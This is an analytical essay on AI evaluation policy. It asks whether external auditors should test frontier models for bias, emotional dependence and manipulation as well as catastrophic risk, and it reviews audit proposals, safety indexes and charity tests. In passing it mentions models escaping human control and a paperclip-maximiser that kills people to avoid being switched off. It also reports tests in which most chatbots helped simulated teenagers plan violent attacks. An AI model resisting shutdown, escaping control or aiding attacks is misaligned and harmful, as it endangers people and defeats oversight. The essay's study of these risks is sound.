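Britain had an equality commission and a data-protection regulator long before it had an institute for testing AI. Many countries have similar bodies, along with labour inspectors and consumer agencies. They can receive complaints and apply laws about which differences in treatment are acceptable. A laboratory that tests language models would have to learn this work from the beginning, and its judgments about fairness would not be legally binding.

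The critics' own principles about who should decide also support leaving these harms to other regimes. Khlaaf and Myers West want the public, not AI companies, to decide how much risk is acceptable. An equality regulator acting under a statute has a better claim to make that decision than a consultancy that OpenAI has engaged. The Frontier Model Forum adds that countries broadly agree on the dangers in its members' frameworks, whereas cultural factors may shape how people see other risks from AI. If so, a single fairness test, written in California and applied worldwide, would be a poor substitute for national law.

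Anderljung and colleagues would rely on existing authorities even for some weapons risks. Their proposal excludes narrow models, such as a program built to find the most toxic chemical compounds, because other laws and regulators should already cover anyone who makes a dangerous tool on purpose. Where the law has a gap, they want governments to amend it urgently. So they divide the work by what each regime can handle, not just by how severe the danger is.

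Their account of regulators elsewhere is less encouraging. In 2023 they found that regulators could see little of AI models in general, and that non-governmental groups provided most of the visibility that existed. They note that regulators have a poor record of monitoring online platforms. They warn that an authority without enough technical staff becomes dependent on the industry it oversees and enforces its rules less well.

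An official may know discrimination law thoroughly but not know how to test whether a model breaks it. She would have to hire people who can, or rely on the developer's account. Anderljung and colleagues ask governments to pioneer methods of testing AI in health care, finance and hiring. These fields have long-established regulators but evidently still lacked the tests. The existence of regulators might therefore be a reason for more external evaluation of societal harms, with regulators as the clients and evaluators doing the technical work.

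### Scarce testers and secret work

Someone testing whether a model helps make a pathogen has to know what a working laboratory procedure looks like. Most AI researchers don't, and METR's founder cited the need for such expertise as a reason for starting with autonomy instead of biology.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test for misuse works only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding a model's dangerous abilities. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. Evaluators can gain this advantage if they are allowed to use a version of the model without safety training, or to retrain the model to bring out its abilities. If someone steals a copy of the model, attackers can do the same, so the evaluators' access has to be secure.

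Publishing tests of dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues note that someone could use a dataset for measuring such an ability to train another model to have it, and that the techniques for drawing the ability out could help a criminal. Even the result alone may be sensitive. They compare this with the 1940s, when, by one account, the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb was that it would work.

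A university group studying bias, by contrast, can send thousands of questions to a public chatbot, and it does more good by publishing the results than by hiding them. Shevlane and colleagues cite fairness research as a model of open science because early findings of gender and racial bias helped open new areas of study. If privileged access is scarce, there is a strong case for giving it to people who cannot do their work without it.

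Testing for bias may take little away from testing for catastrophic risk, though. The two need different experts, since a virologist who can judge a laboratory procedure would not otherwise be examining career advice. They do compete for money, computing power and the time of the developer's staff, but a test that sends ordinary questions to an unreleased model need not use much of any of these. Secrecy justifies keeping biological results from a labour economist, but it is a much weaker reason to deny her access to the model, since the developer can admit her under a separate agreement that excludes the biological work.

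Testing the public product has limits beyond the product's late arrival and changing safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues recommend evaluation throughout a model's development because tests of the finished version will probably reveal little about the base model, especially after safety training. For example, training might teach a model to avoid insulting generalisations about an ethnic group, but a business that later adapts the model to score insurance claims might undo part of that training without noticing. An outsider who had tested only the public chatbot would have had no way to examine the model's underlying tendency to make such generalisations.

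Barnett and Thiergart also say that evaluations of what AI systems can do may give early warning of which jobs companies are likely to automate. This benefit doesn't fit neatly with a strict division of work, because an autonomy test that measures how much office work a model can complete unaided is also some evidence about employment, whatever the evaluator meant to study. Using it this way would require little extra testing, but a labour ministry or trade union would need to see the results.

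### Depth and breadth

GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, succeeded in only 5% of cases on a hacking test that asked it to exploit a common type of flaw, in which a program writes more data than its memory can hold. After researchers on a project called Naptime changed the software and tools around the model, it succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and in all of them when it had several attempts.

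Barnett and Thiergart use these figures to show how easily evaluators can underestimate a model. The figures also illustrate the risk of requiring evaluators to cover everything. A team with three weeks to examine 20 subjects might stop at the 5% and report that the risk was low. Anderljung and colleagues say that auditors need enough time and resources because a shallow audit creates false assurance. That could be worse than no audit if it made the developer more confident about releasing a dangerous model.

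They also worry that regulators allowed to decide which capabilities count as dangerous may keep broadening the definition until the rules overburden developers. The Forum's answer is to reserve its members' frameworks for the most severe risks, as an additional layer of scrutiny on top of ordinary risk management.

This argument assumes that the team and budget stay the same while the list of subjects to test gets longer. Where they do, it is sound, and an extra week on bias may well mean a week less on cyberattack. But the present list already combines subjects that have little in common. The Forum reports that every member's framework covers at least two of three domains: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and autonomous behaviour. Nobody expects one expert to test them all. Shevlane and colleagues hoped for a large supply of auditors who would together cover many areas of risk,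 and regretted that it did not yet exist.

For some subjects, the extra work might be modest. To measure manipulation as a dangerous capability, Google DeepMind designed a game in which a model must get a person to say a particular word in conversation, without the person knowing the model's goal. An evaluator who can run such a study has much of what she would need to test whether a companion chatbot manipulates its customers, although she would have to measure an outcome that matters more in their lives than saying one word.

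Another problem with a rule that evaluators should finish testing for severe dangers before they start on anything else is that they could always justify another week on weapons. As Barnett and Thiergart explain, a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a better method may succeed where the last one failed. Whoever sets the budget therefore has to decide when another week on weapons is worth less than a first week on something nobody has examined.

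### What has to be true of the other regimes

Leaving a harm to another regime is reassuring only if that regime deals with it. An authority or court must be responsible for each harm. That body, or an evaluator working for it, must be able to get access to the model or to the records of the organisation using it. The body must then carry out tests or require them. A data-protection office with a legal right to demand records might have no staff who could analyse them. An equality body might have excellent analysts but have to wait for a complaint from people who don't know that a model has treated them unfairly.

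Some of the arguments depend on these conditions more than others. The appeal to courts fails if victims can't sue, and the appeal to existing expertise fails if the experts can't examine a model. The argument from scarcity would hold even if consumer agencies did nothing, because few people can test whether a model helps with biological weapons and it would still be sensible to keep them on that work. But this argument shows only how those people should spend their time, not that anyone is testing for bias.

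Leaving harms to other regimes is easier to defend for discrimination in lending or housing, because legislators in many countries have already made somebody responsible for it. It is much harder to defend for a gradual worsening of the information that everyone reads, because its defenders would first have to identify a regime that covers this harm. No single reader has lost enough to sue, and no one deployer has caused it. The harm is close to what Shevlane and colleagues call a structural risk, which they set aside because testing a model would reveal less about it.

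## The case for one audit that covers both kinds of harm

Brundage and colleagues propose that one audit include both catastrophic risk and societal harms. It should cover risks for which a company's action or inaction can be "directly linked" to harm. The harm should be significant, but they set no minimum number of deaths or dollars lost. The same audit can therefore examine a chatbot that encourages one user to hurt himself and one that helps with a bioweapon.

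### What the audit would cover

The proposal sorts these risks into four categories. Intentional misuse includes cyberattacks and weapons, but also fraud, large-scale disinformation and sexual images made without the subject's consent. Unintended behaviour ranges from an AI agent that permanently deletes critical files to a model that escapes human control. Information security covers theft of the model and leaks of customers' data. The last category, "emergent social phenomena", covers harms that develop between people and chatbots, such as addiction, emotional dependence, psychosis and self-harm.

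Brundage and colleagues checked this list against the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms involving AI. The list covered every incident except those that involved no frontier system, such as those with Waymo's self-driving cars, and those that weren't very harmful, such as invented citations in a machine learning book. But the database contains only harms that somebody noticed, so it probably omits most unfair rankings by a tenant-screening tool.

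Like Shevlane and colleagues, they leave out structural risks. For example, people may lose skills by letting AI do their analysis, or a power cut may do more damage because so much of the economy runs on AI. They don't oppose auditing for such risks, and they think transparency rules for companies might help.

The proposal therefore covers much of manipulation, privacy and public information, but leaves out most harms to work. Bias is harder to place because the examples don't include it. A model that steers poorer teenagers away from diplomacy should fall within scope, since its developer presumably didn't intend this behaviour and the developer's training choices are a plausible direct cause. But the examples of unintended behaviour are mostly serious accidents, so an auditor with a short contract could reasonably leave out career advice.

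The audit would examine the whole company instead of a single model, which suits some societal harms. A companion chatbot's memory, the way it adapts to each person and the design of its app may determine whether users become dependent on it. The company can change all three without retraining the model. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift" and want auditors to keep monitoring for changes that make their findings out of date.

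Auditors would also state which of the four levels they worked at, so readers know how much to trust the conclusions. The cost estimates are rough.

| Level | What auditors do | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Test one system for a few weeks and read some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
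| 2, moderate | Spend months repeating some of the company's own tests and interviewing staff | Problems in areas they did not sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Examine any system or decision over several years | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Monitor continuously, including the computing hardware, to catch active deception | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

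Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2, in the near term, for the most advanced developers. Their sample conclusions for the four levels concern cyberattack, a company's release procedure, undisclosed training runs and the retraining of models for dangerous abilities, but not the welfare of users. To find out whether a chatbot makes people dependent, an auditor would probably have to follow users for months or analyse the company's usage records. A three-week audit is too short to follow users, and the auditor might not get the records.

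### Catastrophe by accumulation

A more ambitious argument for a single audit is that societal harms could themselves cause a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI might cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. The decisive type is a single abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine with the goal of making paperclips kills people so that they can't switch it off. The accumulative type is a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

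If the accumulative argument is right, the societal harms that worry Timnit Gebru could lead to the existential catastrophe that Geoffrey Hinton fears. People usually treat the two kinds of harm as separate subjects. Kasirzadeh cites Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google to speak about existential risk. He said in 2023 that his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

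Kasirzadeh takes the causal chain from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance in one part spreads to others through their connections, and feedback loops make it larger. Past some threshold, the whole system changes abruptly.

She imagines how this might happen by 2040. AI-made propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. These problems worsen one another. When governments watch people more closely, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, which further weakens democratic institutions.

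Suppose an attack then cuts off a country's electricity for a week in winter. Most people will follow official advice about where to find heat and water if they trust the authorities. But if they have spent years seeing convincing fakes, many will assume the advice is fake too, which makes a blackout the country could have handled much more dangerous.

If catastrophes can happen this way, it seems that evaluators should include societal harms in their tests for catastrophic risk, though the scenario shows only that such a collapse is conceivable, not how likely it is. Societies also repair themselves. A wave of fake photographs, for example, might lead people to develop better ways to check them. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries but assumes that fragility keeps rising overall.

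She also says that not every social risk has existential implications. An evaluator would need to know which harms matter and how much of each is too much, and she leaves setting those thresholds to other work. Testing for harms only because they might bring down society also raises a moral problem, because it gives little weight to harms that can't. A screening tool that kept a few thousand members of a small minority out of decent housing would be unjust even if it didn't make the country any less stable.

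The hardest problem is that evaluators test individual models, but fragility is a property of a whole society. Kasirzadeh compares the way harms accumulate to the buildup of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor. The comparison partly supports her case, because regulators measure the emissions of individual cars even though no single car changes the climate. But they can add up carbon dioxide from different cars in grams, and nobody has a similar unit for lost trust.

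Her argument also fits badly with the proposed audit. A harm that builds up through many companies' products, and through the reactions of governments and citizens, is hard to link directly to one company. Many of the harms in her scenario are therefore close to the structural risks that Brundage and colleagues set aside. But they point out that auditors who work with several companies can spot patterns across them. If five chatbots had each become slightly more flattering over a year, such an auditor might notice the trend while each company saw only a small change in its own product. The accumulative argument is a good reason to look for such trends, but it doesn't justify including every societal harm in a test for catastrophe.

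### Preparing for both without fearing extinction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to be about as important as the industrial revolution, also argue against choosing between sudden disasters and gradual harms. In October 2026 they argued that governments invest far too little in protecting society from either. They cite a 2019 estimate that adequate preparation for pandemics would cost only $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries, and suggest that voters reward spending on relief more than on preparation. They think cybersecurity is in a worse state, because its experts have no tradition of modelling catastrophes.

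Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of a gradual harm is the effect of chatbots on journalism. People who get their answers from a chatbot click through to news sites far less often than people who use a search engine, which speeds up the decline of newspapers. Narayanan and Kapoor think people neglect sudden risks such as pandemics because they are rare enough to forget, and neglect the decay of institutions because it is slow enough to get used to.

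They still consider warnings of human extinction sincere but wrong, and also counterproductive, partly because the warnings get media attention that more grounded concerns don't.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports a wide list of risks more than it supports a wide audit. They see AI as an amplifier of existing weaknesses, and they object when people treat a danger such as biological attack as a problem to solve by changing the models. If they are right, a health ministry might save more lives by stockpiling protective equipment than by paying for another test of a chatbot. An audit could still show the ministry which weaknesses a new model was likely to amplify.

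### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers both kinds of harm in one assessment. Seven experts graded nine AI companies in six domains, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The domains include current harms, risk assessment (mainly how well a company tests for dangerous abilities) and existential safety (how well a company is preparing to control far more capable systems).

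| Company | Current harms | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | D |
| Z.ai | C- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F | F |
| Meta | D- | D+ | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F |
| xAI | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta on current harms but worse on risk assessment. A reader who saw only one of these results would misjudge how the three companies compare, which is a practical reason to assess both.

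The grades for current harms rest on nine indicators. Four are benchmarks, or collections of standard tests. The others are watermarks on AI-made content, privacy, serious incidents, military use and protection against people who retrain a model to remove its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute let reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator. The reviewers criticised xAI over sexual images made with its chatbot, Grok. According to researchers cited in the evidence, Grok made about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 of children.

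Little of this evidence is about bias. One benchmark includes a test of social discrimination, on which Mistral's model scored 0.14 out of 1 and Z.ai's scored 1. Google's model is listed at 0.00, but this is probably a missing result, because the model's average for the whole benchmark, 0.87, is correct only if the zero is left out. On the fairness section of another benchmark, no model scored above 0.43. The evidence on current harms also includes how often models refuse dangerous questions about viruses, which most people would count as a test for catastrophic risk.

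The Future of Life Institute concedes that this domain probably understates the scope of harm. It says benchmarks don't capture harms such as effects on education, users' loss of independent thought and environmental costs, and it plans to cover more of them. One reviewer also complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't discuss how they choose which risks to test for.

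The Index shows that one panel can grade both kinds of harm. It is much weaker evidence that one team could test for both inside a company, because the panel had no privileged access to the models and relied on public information and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered.

### Cost, competence and standards

A wider audit would presumably cost more, and Brundage and colleagues don't estimate how much of the cost would come from auditing for societal harms. At $1 million each, level 2 audits of the nine companies in the Index would cost $9 million, which is little for an industry that trains frontier models. Finding skilled staff may be harder than funding the audits.

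They propose matching the depth of an audit to what is at stake. Higher levels make sense for the risks that worry people most, or where companies have strong incentives to cut corners. This also partly answers the worry that a longer list of risks leads to shallower tests, since auditors could examine cyberattacks at level 2 and emotional dependence at level 1. But the maker of a companion chatbot may earn more when its users can't stop talking to it, and that incentive might justify the deeper audit for emotional dependence.

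Few organisations employ virologists, security engineers and clinical psychologists all together. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit, though they accept that accountability can weaken when several organisations share a job. They would also train academics to do some of the work, and they suggest specialist certificates for auditors in subjects such as alignment, cybersecurity and biosecurity. None of these would qualify an auditor to judge discrimination or emotional dependence. Certificates in those subjects would be easy to add, but somebody would still have to find and train the auditors.

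Auditors also need a standard to audit against, and the proposal offers three: the company's own policies, the regulations that apply to it and the industry's best practice. If none of these deals with emotional dependence, an auditor has little to check it against, however wide the official scope. Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors should be free to define their own measures instead of accepting the company's. They also want a non-profit body to set standards for auditors and discipline those who fall short, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for financial auditors in the United States. Governments would approve the body's standards, and its board would have significant representation from outside the AI and auditing industries.

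Even an agreed standard can backfire. If auditors measured users' dependence by conversation length, a company might end each conversation sooner and send more notifications to prompt new ones. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger, and recommend setting lasting goals but letting auditors change their methods quickly. That should work well for preventing model theft, which every developer wants to do, but it will be harder for fairness, because people disagree about the goal.

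## Whether outsiders already test for societal harms

Outsiders already test AI models for some societal harms. They have published hundreds of results on bias, and charities have tested how chatbots respond to teenagers in distress. But most of these tests were of products that companies had already released, and outsiders have tested for some harms much less than for others.

### The state of testing at the end of 2023

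In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), Rauh, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected more than 200 safety tests that researchers and companies had published between January 2018 and December 2023. Of these, 95 dealt with stereotypes, hateful language and the misrepresentation of particular groups. Far fewer dealt with malicious use, a category that includes both fraud and weapons, and few dealt with harm to users' independence or to jobs and the environment.

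The count of 95 tests makes the coverage look better than it was. Almost a quarter of them measured whether a model associates certain jobs with men and others with women. Two of the best known, Winogender and Winobias, originally tested whether software could work out whom a pronoun refers to. A program that always takes "she" to mean the nurse and "he" to mean the surgeon is relying on a stereotype. Developers later reused these tests to measure bias in large language models, and OpenAI borrowed the idea to examine its image generator DALL-E 2. A model could pass all of these gender tests and still recommend less ambitious careers to teenagers from poorer families, because none of them measures class bias.

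Rauh and colleagues also found only four tests of audio and none of video. Speech software often works better for some dialects than for others, but they found no test that would reveal this in a generative model. Most of the tests they found examined a model's output but not the people using it. They think this is partly because anyone can send questions to a model through a public interface, while companies keep their training data and filters private.

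### What developers and outsiders publish

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares developers' tests with outsiders' tests, which that review did not do. It draws on 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 sources that appeared after release, all gathered between July and October 2025. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from developers. In the other 20, a developer reported results for its own model and for other companies' models.

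The team scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven dimensions of social impact. A report gets 0 if it gives no evaluation, 1 for a vague statement such as "we check for bias", 2 if it gives a result without explaining the method properly, and 3 if a reader could understand how the developer ran the test. For environmental and financial costs, the team scored figures on computing and spending instead of test results.

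Developers had an average score of 0.77, and outsiders 2.64. The table shows how often developers scored 0 in the reports they published at release, and how many results outsiders published. An outsider who tested ten models for bias would add ten results to the last column.

| Dimension | Developer reports scoring 0 (of 186) | Outsiders' results |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 125 | 465 |
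| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 | 1,388 |
| Worse performance for some groups | 121 | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 109 | 154 |
| Privacy | 154 | 162 |
| Financial costs | 100 | 164 |
| Data and content moderation labour | 171 | 0 |

Outsiders do test for bias, and have produced 465 results on bias and 386 on unequal performance. But they concentrate on sensitive content, which accounts for about half of all their results, and on popular models. Reuel and colleagues found 29 outside results on bias for Anthropic's models and 27 for Google's, and none for the model from the Emirati company G42.

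The last row covers the people who label training data and those who screen out violent or abusive material. Only 15 of the 186 developer reports (8.06%) mentioned their working conditions, and the team found nothing by outsiders that it could count. Outsiders can't learn from a chatbot's answers how many people labelled its data, in which countries, or what they earned. Environmental impact is also hard to assess from outside. One interviewee complained that some computing providers won't reveal even the zip code of a data centre, although its location affects how much power it uses.

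The seven dimensions leave out several of the harms in this dispute. Reuel and colleagues wanted properties that a developer could assess without knowing how people would use the model, so they set aside effects on trust, inequality and the wider labour market. The dimensions also omit emotional dependence. Their figures are therefore good evidence about testing for bias and offensive content, but weak evidence about testing for the manipulation of users or damage to public information.

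### How fair the comparison is

The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 comes partly from how the team counted. Each of the 186 developer reports was scored on all seven dimensions, and 873 of those 1,302 scores were zeros. An outside study of bias did not get a zero for omitting carbon emissions. The developers' average therefore reflects both how often they reported anything and how much detail they gave, while the outsiders' average reflects only the detail.

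The gap is much smaller without the zeros. The 61 developer reports that addressed bias averaged about 2.1 on it, while outsiders' results on bias averaged 2.8 for both Google's models and Anthropic's. So most developers say nothing about bias when they release a model, and those that do give somewhat less detail than outsiders.

It is still reasonable to give a developer zero on a subject its report omits, because customers and regulators tend to rely on the report that comes with a model, whereas nobody expects one academic paper to cover all seven subjects. But the low average covers 186 reports from more than 50 developers, many of which have never built a frontier model, so it doesn't describe the largest companies. On bias, Google averaged 2.0, OpenAI 1.47 and Anthropic 1.22, against about 0.7 for all developers, though xAI scored zero on every subject.

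The team probably raised the outsiders' average by keeping only peer-reviewed papers when it searched for research. Reviewers usually insist that authors explain their methods, which is what earns a 3. A charity's report or a blog post might have scored lower, but leaving such work out also means the table understates the total amount of outside testing.

Reuel and colleagues say that they assessed whether information was present, not whether the method was sound, so a high score doesn't mean that a test was good. A researcher's full description of a test that covers only men, women and ten occupations can earn a 3, while a developer that ran a much better test but published one sentence about it would get a 1. The scores seem reliable as a measure of detail, since two people independently scored 390 items and agreed exactly on 333.

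The team also reports that developers have been disclosing less over time, particularly about the environment and bias. The average for the environment fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The trend for bias is much less even. The average fell from 0.94 in early 2024 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the following quarter, the highest since early 2023. The dataset includes only 11 models released that quarter, so a few companies that disclosed a lot could have produced the increase.

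Comparing each company with its own past avoids this problem. Meta described its bias tests in detail for OPT and its first two Llama models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic. Some large companies probably say less about bias than they used to, but the quarterly averages don't show a steady decline across the industry.

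### What the interviewees said

The team interviewed ten people in the autumn of 2025 to find out why developers report so little. Five worked for companies, and the rest for non-profits, universities and a civil-society organisation. The team recruited them through its own contacts and contacts of contacts, so the interviews are better for suggesting explanations than for measuring how common each is.

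One company employee said that such evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The employee also said that bias was not a priority and mentioned the political climate. A university researcher said that companies already treat toxic language as a business risk because it can embarrass them, whereas bias is less closely tied to their reputation. This fits the table, where developers say more about sensitive content than about anything else. Another interviewee thought sensitive content was also easier to measure, at least once the tester has chosen a cultural background.

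Someone at another company said firms had stopped reporting on the environment because they didn't want to look bad. Others described practical obstacles, such as too few staff and the time it takes to design a new test.

Reuel and colleagues conclude that the gaps have different causes. They think reliable methods are missing for privacy and labour, so even a willing developer would struggle to assess them. Companies published environmental figures in earlier years and then stopped, which suggests that they could publish them again. Outsiders could help develop a method for testing privacy, but they can't calculate emissions from figures that a company withholds.

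### Cooperative evaluations

The table leaves out tests by evaluators with privileged access, which much of this dispute is about. Reuel and colleagues were searching specifically for tests of bias, privacy and offensive content. They looked at reports of cooperative evaluations by the British government's institute, METR, Apollo Research and others, but left these reports out of the dataset because they covered other subjects, such as biosecurity.

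This supports the critics' more modest claim that outsiders with privileged access test less for societal harms than for severe ones. Scholars test for bias using public products or models that anyone can download.

The paper does not prove that cooperative tests of societal harms never happen. It does not state how many cooperative reports the team read, and two of the three organisations it names, METR and Apollo Research, chose to specialise in severe risks. A developer might also have hired a consultancy to test for bias and kept the results private. The search ended in October 2025, before OpenAI admitted Transluce, whose assignment covers manipulation.

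### Charities that test products

Many tests of emotional harm come from charities, which rarely publish in peer-reviewed journals. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online harm, tested ChatGPT in 2025 by posing as three 13-year-olds. *AI Gave Them Harmful Advice Half the Time* (Vilcarino, 2025) reports that one child asked about self-harm and suicide, another about eating disorders and the third about drugs or alcohol. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each child and collected 1,200 responses, more than half of which were harmful.

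The researchers collected an average of 20 responses to each prompt, so the result does not rest on one unlucky answer per prompt. But they wrote the 60 prompts to explore dangerous subjects. "More than half" is the rate of harmful answers to those prompts, and it is weak evidence of how often a teenager gets harmful advice in ordinary use. The figure also depends on what CCDH counted as harmful, and CCDH is trying to change company behaviour. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European programme on children's online safety, says that CCDH works with governments to get rules enforced and concentrates on harms that are "happening now".

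In 2025, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, worked with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teen accounts where the companies offered them. Harrison Dupré reports in *Fundamentally Unsafe* that the testers sent thousands of messages suggesting that the user was distressed or in crisis. They credited the companies with improving how their chatbots deal with suicide, but found that the chatbots missed signs of other conditions, including eating disorders, mania and psychosis.

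The chatbots performed much worse in longer conversations. A test that sends one question and marks one answer would miss this. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that testers imitate how young people use a product and have both single exchanges and multi-turn conversations. This takes more work than running a benchmark, but it needs no special access.

Apps built on AI can also need their own tests. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) describes more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy apps, covering 13 conditions. The testers rated one of the most popular apps an "unacceptable" risk. Makers of these apps often advertise clinical oversight, but the testers found the apps frequently no safer than general chatbots. Testing only the underlying models could not have shown whether the app makers' additions helped.

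Civil-society groups test for more than societal harms. In late 2025, CCDH and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence and put 18 scenarios to ten chatbots. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight of the ten were willing to help. DeepSeek ended a conversation about choosing a long-range rifle with "Happy (and safe) shooting!", according to ASIS International's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. A school shooting would almost always fall below a floor of 100 deaths, but few people would describe it as a societal harm like bias. It belongs to a middle group of severe crimes that both charities and governments have started to test for.

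The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 murder of 51 Muslim worshippers in New Zealand, tested 11 chatbots to learn how they might affect someone who is only beginning to explore extremist ideas. Its adviser Mackenzie Rice explains in The Wayfinder's *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* that existing tests for terrorism, which she considers critical, had concentrated on practical help such as planning attacks, producing propaganda and developing weapons.

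### What a public account does not provide

When a charity publishes a critical test, the company can answer that the product has changed. After the test of chatbots and teenage mental health, a Meta spokesperson told Education Week (2025) that the testing took place before Meta introduced important safety updates. This may well have been true, but the charity could check only by repeating the test, and Meta might have changed the product again before the new results were published.

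Even a government auditor can end up publishing results about older models. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested four public chatbots in the spring of 2026 to see whether they would help plan attacks, and published its findings in November. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), Google said the tests involved earlier models. OpenAI said it had rerun the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them. The GAO's report included no independent check of OpenAI's claim.

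An evaluator with access before release could report a fault in time for the developer to fix it or delay the launch. But Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some evaluators now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says that evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side" because the access is voluntary. People testing for bias would face the same pressures if developers gave them access on the same terms, and a study built on long conversations with a chatbot might not fit into a few days.

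Safeguards on a public product are less of an obstacle to testing whether a chatbot is safe for a child, since the child will use it with them on. But they make it harder to tell why the product's behaviour has changed. If ChatGPT stops giving a 13-year-old advice about extreme dieting, OpenAI might have retrained the model or added a filter that catches those particular questions but lets through the same request in different words. An outsider could try many rewordings, but could find out much faster with access to the version without filters.

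Two of the companies removed parts of the GAO investigators' chat histories, and the GAO similarly couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or an error.

A test with an invented teenager can show that a chatbot will give harmful advice, but not how many real teenagers ask for it or what they do afterwards. If a service held a million conversations a day with teenagers, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 100 conversations a day like those in CCDH's test, while a rate of one in a million would mean one. The developer could estimate the rate from its usage records, but it would have to protect users' privacy before showing those records to anyone else.

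Outsiders also need permission to test models. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) reports that the terms of some models prevent academics from testing sensitive uses, such as job interviews and police interviews, where organisations have already begun to try out AI. A company may have good reason to stop its customers from using a chatbot to choose whom to hire, but if the same rule applies to researchers, they can't legitimately test whether the chatbot would choose unfairly. The paper proposes a standard "Research Use" addendum that would allow such work with ethical oversight.

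Researchers who break a company's terms risk losing their accounts and possibly being sued. One of the companies in the GAO's tests suspended an investigator's account after the testing ended. A university researcher relying on that account for a long study would have lost access, though suspension may be the right response when a user appears to be planning an attack.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that outside evaluators are more numerous and more independent than a company's own staff and contractors, because thousands of people are willing to look for faults and they have no contract with the developer to protect. According to the report, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a "safe harbour", a promise of legal protection for people who test AI in the public interest. People who look for security flaws in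 ordinary software already have some protection of this kind.

Brundage and colleagues want a safe harbour to protect researchers from account suspensions as well as lawsuits, if they report faults responsibly and don't misuse what they find. They point out that developers don't need to wait for legislation. A company could publicly permit testing, set up a channel for reports on a wide range of harms, and promise not to retaliate against critics.

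HackerOne (2026), a company that connects businesses with people who find security flaws, has written a standard promise of this kind for AI. CyberScoop reports that it builds on the US Department of Justice's decision four years earlier to stop prosecuting people for good-faith security research. The promise protects researchers only if the developer adopts it. CyberScoop describes it as covering AI behaviour that can affect security, so a researcher who finds that a model ranks applicants unfairly might have to argue that the promise covers that kind of flaw.

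## Whether such harms can be measured in a model before release

Early access to a model would help outsiders find bias or manipulation only if the harm shows up before people use the model. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations* distinguishes tests for bias in a model's outputs from tests of what a malicious user could do with the model, which have to account for that user's skill and situation.

A test score is not an amount of harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly on the share of answers that pass or fail. To get from that share to an amount of harm, an evaluator needs two more numbers:

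Expected harm = failure rate × number of risky uses × average harm per failure

Two chatbots that each answer 2% of questions about medicines badly can do very different amounts of harm if one gets a hundred times as many such questions. Yu and colleagues calculate that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in the risk they pose in use. Before release, an evaluator can measure the failure rate but has to estimate the number of uses and the harm.

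Tests for severe dangers also have this weakness, since evaluators don't know how many criminals will try to use a model for cyberattacks. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

### Bias and the employer's cut-off

Suppose a language model scores job applications from two ethnic groups. Each group's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread. The averages are 0.2 standard deviations apart, so the curves overlap by about 92%.

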